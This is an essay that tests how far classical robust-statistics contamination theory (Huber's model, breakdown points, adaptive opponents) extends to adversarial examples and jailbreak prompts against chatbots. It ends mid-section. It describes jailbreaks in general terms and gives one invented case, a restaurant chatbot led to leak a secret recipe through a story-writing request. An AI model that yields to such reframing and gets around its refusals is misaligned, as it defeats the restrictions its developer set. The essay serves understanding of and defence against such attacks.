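# Distributional robustness, adversarial robustness and jailbreak prompts: how far the contamination framework reaches

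## What robustness means in statistics and in AI security

Robustness is a procedure's ability to give good results when conditions differ from those its designer had in mind. Statisticians have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly by asking how a few bad measurements affect an estimate. Computer security researchers use the same word, but their concern is that someone will deliberately give a machine-learning system an input it gets wrong. The newest case is the jailbreak prompt, which is text written to make an AI chatbot give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Both fields study worst cases and small departures from expected conditions, but whether the statistical theory covers the security problem depends on what each field means by a departure.

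### Basic terms

The *nominal distribution*, written P, is the distribution of inputs or data that the designer assumes or has sampled. If someone builds a spam filter from a year of one office's email, P is the distribution of the email that such an office receives. A *loss* scores how badly the system did on one input, here always on a scale from 0 to 1: the filter's loss is 1 when it puts a message in the wrong folder and 0 when it puts it in the right one. *Risk* is expected loss, the average over inputs drawn from P:

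R(f) = E_{x∼P}[ℓ(f, x)],

where f is the system, x an input and ℓ(f, x) the loss on that input. A filter that misfiles 3 messages in every 100 has a risk of 0.03. Because risk is an average, it can hide a total failure on something rare. If one message in ten thousand is of a kind that the filter always misfiles, those failures add only 0.0001 to its risk.

An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample of data into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as taking the average of five measurements of a table as its length. A *classifier*, such as a spam filter, assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A *deployed model* has finished its training and now receives inputs from users, as a chatbot on a public website does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks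 partly by the stage at which they happen. *Poisoning* interferes with a model during training, for instance through the training data, while *evasion* leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the inputs it receives once deployed.

### Small deviations from an assumed distribution

Every statistical conclusion rests partly on data and partly on assumptions, for example that the observations are independent or that their errors are normally distributed. In the classic textbook *Robust Statistics*, Huber and Ronchetti (2009) point out that nobody supposes these assumptions to be exactly true. People rely on them because they believe a small error in the model will cause only a small error in the conclusion, but for some of the most common procedures this belief is false. Huber and Ronchetti therefore define robustness narrowly, as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions".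 They focus mainly on *distributional robustness*, which concerns cases where the shape of the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed one. They call this the most important and best understood case, and say that much less is known about failures of the other standard assumptions.

Suppose five measurements of a table's width, in decimetres, are 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.2 and 10.3. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 10.2. If someone misplaces a decimal point and records one of the 10.2s as 102, the mean jumps to 28.56 but the median stays at 10.2. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, calls the median in some sense the most robust estimator of this kind, since it tolerates wrong values in up to half of the sample.

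The example that did most to start the field of robust statistics involved errors that are hard to spot. Early in the twentieth century the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington recommended measuring the scatter of observations by their mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. The statistician Ronald Fisher answered that the root mean square deviation is about 12% more efficient when the data are exactly normal, and that seemed to settle it. In 1960 John Tukey asked what happens when a small share of the observations have errors three times as large as the rest, though still normal and centred on the same value. Huber and Ronchetti report that 2 such observations in 1,000 are enough to cancel Fisher's 12%. At around 5%, Eddington's measure is twice as efficient, so roughly twice as much data is needed for Fisher's measure to do equally well. According to Huber (2002), in *John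 W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was apparently the first to see how much damage such seemingly minor departures from normality can do. Tukey emphasized departures that an analyst can barely detect, because gross ones, such as a slipped decimal point, get noticed.

Hampel collected figures on how common bad data is. One engineer put "wild shots" at about 10% of engineering data, a spot check of medical records in a clinic turned up 8 to 12% gross errors, and a comparison of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. Hampel concluded that data usually contain 5 to 10% wrong values. The figures are old and come from particular fields, so they are a poor guide to error rates in any modern dataset, but they explain why statisticians settled on guarding against a small fraction of bad observations.

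Hampel also listed the reasons why models fail to hold exactly: rounding and similar local inaccuracies, gross errors such as copying mistakes or measuring a member of the wrong population, and the model being only an approximation in the first place. None of these involves someone deliberately trying to spoil the estimate. Rounding and gross errors both count as small deviations, but in different senses, since rounding shifts every observation slightly and a gross error can shift one observation by any amount.

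The word "robust" entered statistics in 1953, and Peter Huber supplied the theory in a 1964 paper on estimating a location parameter. In his model, most data follow the assumed distribution, but a small fixed fraction may come from a different distribution. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's paper as the founding paper of the field because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

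### Inputs that an opponent chooses

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the security tradition to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter (one that adds up a score for each word) while leaving the message readable. Spammers misspelt words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began to put their text inside images. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added random noise patterns to the images to defeat it. Spammers adapt to the defence in this way, whereas copying errors in a dataset do not change when the statistician switches from the mean to the median.

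For this reason, security researchers start with a threat model, a description of the opponent. Biggio and Roli's version covers the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker can change. The strictest test assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system, including the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because it shows how far performance can fall in the worst case.

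Many people date the subject from a later discovery about images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled everything an ostrich. They named such inputs *adversarial examples*. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. When they added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

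Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. An opponent who may shift each pixel by at most r can change the total score by r·m·n by shifting every pixel in the direction that its weight makes harmful. This effect grows with the number of pixels, and even a small picture of a digit has 784. Random shifts mostly cancel out. The argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. A network they attacked in this way misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

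Researchers set the limit r so that an opponent can make only changes too small to alter what a picture shows. Without it, the opponent could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the system would be correct to label it "dog". Researchers measure a system by its *adversarial risk*, the expected loss when the opponent replaces each input with the one within distance r that causes the greatest loss.

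### How a language model refuses, and what a jailbreak prompt does

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of writing, after which it will continue almost any text, harmful or harmless. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns it into an assistant. Some of those good answers are refusals of requests that the developer wants it to decline. The model learns to refuse because training adjusts its parameters to make refusal likely after certain inputs, not because it consults a list of forbidden questions. Developers also add safeguards around the model. The system prompt, the instructions that the developer or application designer places before the user's text, can tell the model what to avoid. Separate filters, which may be plain programs or other trained models, can check the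 user's message before the model answers or check the answer before the user sees it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied attacks on systems that combined system prompts, filters written as ordinary code, and filters that were themselves language models. Some developers also train their models on attacks that have already worked.

Vassilev and colleagues use *jailbreak* to mean an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusals. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has been trained to keep the recipe for the house soup secret. It politely refuses when a customer asks for the recipe. The customer then requests the same information in a different form, as a short story in which an old cook teaches an apprentice to make the soup step by step, and the chatbot writes the story with the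 recipe in it.

A simple loss for this case is 1 if the chatbot gives away the recipe and 0 if it does not. But a chatbot that refuses every request then has a perfect score, so a usable loss must also count refusals of harmless questions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a deeper problem in *Position*, which is that "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often let another language model decide what qualifies. It is also not always clear what should count as an attack. For example, someone who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it obtains harmful output but learns nothing new.

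Rando and colleagues also identify a difference between image attacks and jailbreaks that directly affects the comparison with statistics. An image's correct label depends on its content, so it makes sense to require that an altered image stay close to the original. A response that the developer has ruled out is unwelcome whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak attacker has no original to stay close to and can type anything.

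### Three claims to test

The idea that classical robustness already covers jailbreak prompts breaks up into three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

Crafted inputs resemble the contamination in Huber's theory because a deployed model receives mostly ordinary requests, with a small fraction ε from people trying to make it fail, and the theory allows that fraction to follow any distribution. But the classical theory concerns estimates computed from contaminated data, whereas a deployed model has already been trained when a crafted input arrives. Treating crafted inputs as contamination also assumes that ε can be known and that average loss is what the developer cares about.

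The second claim, that robustness to worst-case perturbation is a kind of distributional robustness, is mathematical. If an opponent moves each input by at most r, the inputs follow a new distribution that is close to P in the sense that no point has moved far, though the two may share almost no points. The claim holds if adversarial risk equals the worst ordinary risk over all distributions that are close to P in this sense.

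The last claim is that jailbreak prompts fit one of these two descriptions. This is useful only if some fraction or distance is large enough to cover the prompts people actually write and small enough that a guarantee is still possible. The soup story shows why this is hard to judge by eye. Its wording is far from that of the plain question it replaced, but people ask chatbots for short stories every day.

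## Contamination neighbourhoods in classical statistics

Whether crafted inputs count as contamination depends on what Huber's theory lets an opponent do. His 1964 model describes data that come from a mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the nominal distribution, H is any distribution whatever, and ε, the *contamination fraction*, is a fixed number. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from H otherwise, and the statistician cannot see which. The *contamination neighbourhood* of P is the set of all such mixtures for a given ε. If P describes an office's ordinary email and ε is 0.1, the neighbourhood contains every stream of messages in which nine in ten, on average, are ordinary office email, whatever the remaining tenth may be.

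### Adding, removing and replacing data

In Huber's model the opponent only adds data. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* also defines a subtractive model, in which the opponent removes a share ε of the data P would have produced, for example by throwing away every complaint. Removal usually does less harm, because one added value can move a mean by any amount, while removing one value moves it a lot only if the sample already contained an extreme value.

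An opponent who can do both takes away a share ε of P's probability and puts the same amount somewhere else. The distributions within this opponent's reach are exactly those whose *total variation distance* from P is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Every mixture in Huber's neighbourhood lies in this total variation ball, since Q(A) − P(A) = ε(H(A) − P(A)), which is at most ε in absolute value. The ball also contains distributions outside the neighbourhood. For example, moving the top 5% of a normal distribution to the point zero gives a distribution within 0.05 of the original in total variation. It belongs to no contamination neighbourhood of the original with ε below 1, because a mixture keeps at least a share 1 − ε of P's probability in every region, and this distribution has none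 where the top 5% was.

In all of these models, the opponent first chooses a distribution, and the statistician then receives independent draws from it. Under *strong contamination*, the opponent instead inspects all n observations drawn from P, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. The opponent can therefore remove the most informative observations and choose the replacements based on those that remain.

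### Crafted outliers are already in the model

The history of the subject encourages readers to take "contamination" to mean accidental noise. Hampel's sources of bad data were all accidents, and Tukey's outliers were larger random errors. Even Huber's founding paper dealt mainly with a kind of outlier that is easier to handle. He recalls in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (Huber, 2009) that he had allowed only symmetric contamination, in which errors above and below the true value balance out.

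Huber assumed exact symmetry for a mathematical reason. Asymmetric outliers bias an estimate by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows, whereas random error shrinks like 1/√n. In a large enough sample this bias dominates, and the best estimator is then the median, which wastes information when the data are clean. Huber calls the symmetry assumption "repugnant" and contrary to the spirit of robustness, but notes that his later finite-sample theory does without it and arrives at much the same estimators. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) also uses the full neighbourhood, including asymmetric distributions.

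When H is unrestricted, a guarantee over the neighbourhood holds even for the worst possible H. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by defining Huber's model so that an opponent may choose H knowing both the true distribution and the algorithm. Outliers designed to ruin a particular estimator are therefore one possible choice of H, and the theorems already cover them. The model limits only how much of the data the opponent controls. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that this may be more pessimistic than necessary, but an algorithm with such a guarantee works against any errors, provided there are not too many.

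### Capping the influence of each point

The classical way to handle outliers is to keep every data point but limit how much any one of them can affect the estimate. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) list three problems with cleaning the data first and then using ordinary methods. Outliers are hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to compare them with, several outliers can mask one another so that none looks odd, and any mistakes in the cleaning leave data that no longer follow the assumed distribution.

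Take P to be the standard normal distribution, with mean and median both zero, and let ε be 0.1. If the outliers all sit at 1,000, the mean of the mixture is 100, and if they sit at a million it is 100,000. An opponent can therefore drag the mean anywhere. For the median, the worst case is that all the outliers lie on one side, say far to the right. Half of the total probability must lie below the median m, and only the clean 90% contributes anything there, so

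0.9 · Φ(m) = 1/2,

where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below m. For a general contamination fraction the solution is

m = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

which is about 0.14 when ε is 0.1. It makes no difference whether the outliers sit at 5 or at a million, because the median depends only on which side of it they fall.

*Short course on robust statistics* gives Huber's proof that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.14 if it moves with the data, meaning that adding 3 to every observation adds 3 to the estimate. The proof constructs two contaminated versions of the same standard normal distribution that have identical shapes but lie 0.28 apart. The estimator must therefore give answers 0.28 apart. The right answer is zero for both, so at least one of the estimates is wrong by at least 0.14. More data does not help, because the bound holds even when the statistician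 knows the contaminated distribution perfectly.

Hampel's *influence function* makes the idea of a pull exact. Mix a tiny share t of extra probability at a point x into P, and measure how fast the estimate T changes:

IF(x) = lim_{t→0} [T((1 − t)P + tΔₓ) − T(P)] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution that always gives the value x. For the mean of a standard normal distribution the influence of x is x itself, which has no upper limit. For the median it is about +1.25 for every x above zero and −1.25 for every x below. Multiplying 1.25 by a contamination fraction of 0.1 gives 0.125, close to the exact worst case of 0.14, although the influence function strictly describes only infinitesimal contamination.

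Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the value T at which the differences xᵢ − T add up to zero. Huber's version first caps each difference at ±k:

Σᵢ max(−k, min(k, xᵢ − T)) = 0.

Points within k of the centre count as they do in a mean, while points further out count only as above or below it. In the earlier table example, where the recorded widths were 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.3 and a mistyped 102, setting k to 0.2 gives an estimate of 10.25. The wrong value pulls with a force of 0.2 instead of nearly 92, and it would pull no harder if it were 1,020. A very large k gives the mean, a very small one gives the median, and the best k in between depends on ε. For a normal distribution with 10% symmetric contamination, the best k is about 1.14 standard deviations.

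The same device works for deciding between two hypotheses. The usual test takes the ratio of each observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, then multiplies these ratios. A single observation that is nearly impossible under one hypothesis can therefore determine the result. Huber and Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that the best test under contamination keeps each ratio between a fixed minimum and maximum before multiplying.

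### The breakdown point

Capping each point's influence stops a few outliers from doing unlimited damage, but enough outliers can still do it. The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest contamination fraction at which an opponent can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its value on clean data. *Breakdown and Groups* credits David Donoho and Huber with a version for a particular sample, which is the smallest number of observations that someone must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by n. That number is one for the mean and three for the median of five table widths, since after two alterations the median still lies within the range of the three unaltered values.

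In a large sample, the mean therefore has a breakdown point of practically zero, while the median has one of 1/2, the highest possible for an estimator that shifts along with the data. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that other estimators also reach 1/2 if, like his own, they use a symmetric penalty and a data point's pull on the estimate never decreases with distance but stays below some cap.

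The breakdown point is the level of contamination at which an estimate becomes worthless, but accuracy suffers well before that. The table shows the furthest an opponent can shift the median of a standard normal distribution, in standard deviations. The total variation figures are larger because, under total variation, the opponent can also remove values from the left-hand side. Moving a share ε of the distribution from the far left to the far right shifts the median to Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

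| Contamination fraction ε | Largest shift, Huber's model | Largest shift, total variation ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

*Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that strong contamination lets the opponent do no more damage than the right-hand column shows, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. So seeing the data first gives the opponent almost no advantage against the median.

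Huber came to think that his colleagues overemphasized breakdown points, and multivariate data support his view. In his essay on Tukey, he writes that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

### Data with many dimensions

Suppose each observation is a list of d numbers, such as measurements of thousands of genes in one patient, and the aim is to estimate the average list. The simplest robust method takes the median of each coordinate separately. This has a breakdown point of 1/2 whatever the dimension, but an opponent can shift every median slightly in the same direction, and these small errors add up to a distance of order ε√d.

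With 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates and ε at 0.1, the opponent can make every outlier equal to 0.2 in every coordinate. That value is ordinary, so checking one coordinate at a time would not reveal the outliers. But because 0.2 is above 0.14, they shift each median by the full 0.14, and the estimate ends up 14 units from the truth. The plain mean would be off by only 2 units here, although other outliers could move it without limit.

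Statisticians knew of a better estimator, Tukey's median for many dimensions, which is roughly the point that lies deepest inside the data from every direction. For normal data its error is of order ε regardless of d, which is the best possible. However, its breakdown point against added outliers is only 1/3 in two or more dimensions, so anyone ranking methods by breakdown point would have preferred the coordinate-wise median. The greater obstacle was that computing the Tukey median exactly takes time that grows exponentially with d. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly does not exist.

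For several decades, every known method for many dimensions was slow, had an error that grew with d, or came with no guarantee. In 2016, computer scientists published fast algorithms that avoid the √d growth. *Short course on robust statistics* describes the one by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, which gives each data point a weight, repeatedly lowers the weights of suspicious points, and returns the weighted mean. It finds suspicious points by checking the variance of the data in different directions. A small group of outliers can move the mean noticeably in some direction only by lying far out in that direction, which increases the variance there.

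In the example, the outliers show up along the diagonal, the direction in which all the coordinates increase together. Each outlier lies 20 units from the centre along it, and the variance is about 37, where clean data would give 1. The opponent can escape detection by moving the outliers inwards, but then they hardly move the mean. The algorithm therefore only has to identify the outliers that noticeably affect the estimate.

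### When the opponent sees the sample

An opponent in Huber's model knows P and the estimator but not the draws. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) calls such an opponent *sample-oblivious*, and one who sees the draws before corrupting them *sample-adaptive*. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of how the two differ, describes the difference as one of quantifier order. Against oblivious opponents, an algorithm must succeed with high probability for each corrupted distribution, whereas against adaptive ones, the clean sample must with high probability be one for which no permitted corruption makes the algorithm fail.

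For some algorithms, it matters a great deal whether the opponent sees the data before corrupting it. Blanc and colleagues describe a program that receives a long series of fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An opponent who can only bias the coin in advance barely changes how often the program answers "yes". An opponent who sees the tosses can count the heads and force either answer by changing fewer than 100 tosses.

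The remedy is to ask for many more tosses than the program needs, let the opponent corrupt them, and then run the program on a random selection. The opponent can still set the total number of heads, but not the number in the selection, because it is drawn after the corruption. Blanc and colleagues proved that this *subsampling* works for every algorithm when the opponent may only add data. They conjectured that it also works when the opponent may remove or replace data.

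Blanc and Valiant proved it for all of these types of corruption at once. Let A be an algorithm that takes n data points, let c ≥ 2 be the number of different values to which the opponent could change any given point (including leaving it alone), and let τ be a small tolerance. Let A′ be the algorithm that takes

m = O(n⁴ (ln c)² / τ⁴)

points, picks n of them at random, and runs A on those. Then for any P and any yes-or-no test of the output, the highest chance of a "yes" that an adaptive opponent can bring about with A′ is within τ of the highest chance that an oblivious opponent can bring about with A. One such test is whether the answer is badly wrong. So if A withstands oblivious opponents, A′ withstands adaptive ones almost as well.

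The proof cannot simply match each adaptive opponent to an oblivious one who uses a single fixed distribution, because some adaptive strategies have no such match even after subsampling. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the opponent may change half of them. An adaptive opponent can turn over whichever side is in the minority, so that the whole sample is equally likely to be all heads or all tails. Two tosses selected at random then always match, and are equally likely to be heads or tails. No single coin behaves like this, but an oblivious opponent who chooses between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin with equal probability produces exactly the same result.

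Blanc and Valiant show that some such random choice always closely imitates the adaptive opponent. If the random choice gives a certain chance of a "yes", at least one of its options must give at least that chance, and that option is an ordinary oblivious corruption. Finding the options is the hard part, and Blanc and Valiant do it by fixing the values of a few points in the corrupted sample, which makes small groups of the remaining points nearly independent of one another.

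The theorem is more useful for showing what is possible in principle than for deciding how much data to collect. For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and an opponent who can only keep or delete each point (so c = 2), the formula gives about 500 billion points, before accounting for an unspecified constant. Some increase is unavoidable, however. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different values a distribution can take, when all of them are equally likely and there are at most M. Roughly √M observations are enough against an oblivious opponent who deletes data, but roughly M are needed against an adaptive one. With around √M observations, only a few values appear twice. These repeats carry the information about the total, and an adaptive opponent can see and delete them.

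Canonne and colleagues found a sharp gap in a more familiar problem, *mean testing*. The task is to decide whether normal data in d dimensions have mean zero or a mean at least α away from zero. With clean data this takes about √d/α² observations, many fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean to that accuracy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number needed against an adaptive opponent is

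max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴),

and against an oblivious one it is

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

With d at 100 million, α at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, these come to roughly 100 million and 5 million observations, so an opponent who can see the data makes the test need about twenty times as many. Estimating the mean has no such gap, because it takes about d/α² observations against either kind of opponent. Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that the gap in mean testing disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. Their oblivious tester depends on a step that is too slow to use in practice.

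These results bear on whether a developer should keep training data secret. Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a possible partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data. Both are right by their own standards, since a factor of twenty counts as small in Blanc and Valiant's theorem but could be decisive for someone paying for the data. Blanc and Valiant also report an exception from later work. One learning problem with infinitely many possible data values can be solved from a finite sample against an oblivious opponent who adds data, but not against an adaptive one. Their own bound grows with the number of values available to the opponent, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

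### What the guarantees require

The classical theory therefore protects against crafted outliers in a dataset. A statistician can estimate a mean to within an error that depends on ε, whatever the outliers are, and usually even if the person who chose them saw the data first.

The clean data must be in the majority, and *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives a short argument for why. Suppose the true distribution is either P₁ or P₂, and the two are at most 2ε apart in total variation. The opponent can turn either one into the mixture (P₁ + P₂)/2, after which the data look the same in both cases. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so once ε reaches 1/2 this works for any two distributions. For example, if half of the recorded table widths cluster around 10 decimetres and half around 14, no calculation can show which half is uncorrupted.

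The statistician must also know something about the clean distribution P. If P could be anything, a value of a million might be a rare but genuine observation, and no finite error bound for the mean is possible. If the clean data are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the unavoidable error is proportional to ε. If the statistician knows only that the standard deviation is at most 1, the unavoidable error is proportional to √ε, so with 1% contamination the error is on the order of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

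Finally, the protection comes from pooling many observations into one answer. The median table width is a good answer because four of the five widths are correct. The mistyped width remains uncorrected, and the guarantee covers only the pooled answer. With a contamination fraction of 0.1, the chance that outliers form the majority of a sample is about 0.03% for eleven observations and 2.8% for three. For a single observation it is 10%, the full contamination fraction. A trained model answering one crafted input also has only a single observation.

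## Contaminated inputs to a model that is already fixed

A prompt reaches a chatbot after training has ended, so the developer can no longer use clean data to outweigh it, as a statistician does by taking the median of a contaminated sample. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, treat this difference in timing as the main one between robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization, which plans for changes after a model is in use.

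### Corruption before and after the decision

Blanchet and colleagues list three ways in which building and using a model can go wrong. The sample may be too small to represent the distribution it came from. Outliers or measurement errors may contaminate the data before the model is fitted. Conditions may also change after deployment, for instance because malicious actors manipulate the inputs. Robust statistics deals with contaminated data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) deals with small samples and changed conditions by choosing a model that minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions around P.

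In DRO, the builder commits to parameters θ, and an opponent then chooses the distribution Q that the inputs will follow. The builder therefore solves a min-max problem,

min_θ max_{Q∈B} E_{x∼Q}[ℓ(θ, x)],

where B is the set of distributions that might occur after deployment. In robust statistics the corruption has already happened, and the sample still holds information about the clean distribution. Blanchet and colleagues argue that the statistician can therefore afford some optimism, and can look for a plausible clean distribution together with parameters that fit it well. This is a min-min problem,

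min_θ min_{Q∈C} E_{x∼Q}[ℓ(θ, x)],

where C is the set of clean distributions that could lie behind the corrupted sample.

The two approaches can give very different answers from the same numbers. Take five table widths, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.3 and 102, and let the loss be the squared error of a guess. A statistician who believes that one reading is corrupt discards the one whose removal lets the other four fit best, which is 102, and guesses the mean of the rest, 10.2. Suppose instead that all five readings are genuine widths of different tables, and that an opponent will choose which table the guess must describe. The safest guess is then 56.05, halfway between the extremes, because any other guess is further from either 10.1 or 102. Compared with the ordinary mean of 28.56, guarding against past corruption lowers the estimate and guarding against future shifts raises it.

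When the data are contaminated, the estimator receives the corrupted sample before it produces an answer, and that answer only has to be right about P. After deployment, the loss is measured on the corrupted inputs themselves. The opponent's knowledge does not explain the difference between the two settings, because many guarantees for contaminated data hold even when the opponent knows the estimator in advance.

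Data poisoning happens before the decision, so a developer can still look for planted documents in the training data, give them less weight or choose a training method that limits their effect. The aim is a model that behaves well on clean inputs. Jailbreak prompts belong on the min-max side because they arrive after the model is fixed. If the developer later trains a new model on users' conversations, a single message can fall on both sides, as a crafted input to the old model and possible poison for the new one.

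### The worst risk of a fixed model

Putting jailbreak prompts on the min-max side does not rule out Huber's neighbourhood, because B can be the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)P + εH. Let f be a model that no longer changes. The average loss over a mixture is the same mixture of the two average losses, so

E_{x∼Q}[ℓ(f, x)] = (1 − ε)R(f) + ε · E_{x∼H}[ℓ(f, x)].

The opponent controls only the last term. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so no choice of H can raise this term above ε times the greatest loss on any single input. An opponent reaches that limit by always sending the input with the greatest loss, or comes as close as desired if no single input attains it. The worst risk over the contamination neighbourhood is therefore

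(1 − ε)R(f) + ε · sup_x ℓ(f, x).

The worst H is thus a point mass, which puts all its probability on one failing input, so the opponent gains nothing from varying the attacks. If the opponent may also remove ordinary inputs, as in the total variation ball, the worst risk for a loss that is either 0 or 1 rises only to R(f) + ε, capped at 1.

Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden answer in one ordinary conversation in a million, so R is 10⁻⁶, and one conversation in a thousand comes from an attacker, so ε is 10⁻³. Of a million conversations, about 999,000 are ordinary and produce 0.999 failures on average. The other 1,000 all fail if the attackers use a prompt that always works. The total is then about 1,001 failures, which is a failure rate of about 0.1% over all conversations but 100% over the attackers' conversations.

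The table repeats the calculation for other contamination fractions, with R still at 10⁻⁶ and each conversation drawn independently.

| Contamination fraction ε | Expected failures in a million conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 86% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 | above 99.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,001 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻² | 10,001 | practically 100% |

With a loss of 0 or 1, a single failing input raises the second term of the formula to its maximum, ε. Any model whose ordinary risk is above zero has such an input, because it must already fail on some ordinary message. An attacker who learned of that message could copy it. Additional failing inputs don't affect this term, so a model with one failing prompt and a model with a billion have the same worst risk if they do equally well on ordinary traffic.

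Suppose a developer compares several models, each with at least one failing input, and picks the one with the smallest worst risk over the contamination neighbourhood. The second term is ε for all of them, so the developer picks the model with the lowest ordinary risk, just as they would have without considering attackers.

Chatbot output is usually partly random, so a prompt may work on some attempts and fail on others. The loss ℓ(f, x) is then the chance of a forbidden answer to prompt x. If the most effective prompt works 30% of the time, the expected number of failures in the example drops from 1,001 to 301. But an attacker who can try ten times, with independent results, still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

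### Frequent failures and single failures

The formula is useful when the total harm is the sum of the harm from each failure. If attackers can get a shop's chatbot to issue a €10 voucher, 1,001 failures cost €10,010, and the shop can decide whether that is acceptable. A company can use the same calculation to estimate how many incidents its staff will have to handle. The result holds whatever the attackers write, which is valuable when nobody can list the possible attacks.

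The worst risk is much less useful when the first failure does most of the harm. For example, the restaurant chatbot must keep a soup recipe secret. Once one customer gets the recipe and publishes it, further disclosures hardly matter. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the worst risk is only two failures per million conversations, but at that rate there is an 86% chance that the recipe gets out within the first million. The restaurant needs to know whether any prompt can extract the recipe, which an average over traffic cannot show. Even if the worst risk is one in a billion, there may be a prompt that works every time but that people rarely send.

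The contamination fraction is also harder to estimate here than in a dataset of measurements. The rate of copying errors depends on how carefully people work, whereas the share of crafted prompts depends on how many people want the chatbot to fail and what they have learned from one another. If someone posts a working prompt on a popular website, ε might rise from 0.1% to 1%. Expected failures per million conversations would then rise from 1,001 to 10,001 without any change to the model.

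### Huber's robust test

A defender of the classical theory can reply that it covers more than estimates from finished datasets. In a hypothesis test, the statistician fixes a rule first, and the rule must still lead to the right decision when some of the observations that arrive later are corrupted. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) shows how to do this with the clipped ratios from the previous section. If an online service can use such a test on incoming prompts, contamination theory protects a system that is already fixed.

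Suppose the service wants to tell attackers' accounts from ordinary ones, and a filter sorts every message into one of three types. The percentages below are invented, and the last column allows for 1% contamination.

| Message type | Ordinary account | Attacker's account | Ratio | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 50% | 0.556 | 0.567 |
| Borderline | 9.9% | 40% | 4.04 | 4.04 |
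| Telltale | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 9.01 |

For each message from an account, the usual test divides the message's share among attackers by its share among ordinary customers. It multiplies these ratios and flags the account if the product is large enough, say 100. A single telltale message is enough to reach 100, but an ordinary customer might send one by accident, or someone else might have borrowed the account. The usual test therefore violates Huber's principle that a small minority of observations should never override the evidence of the majority.

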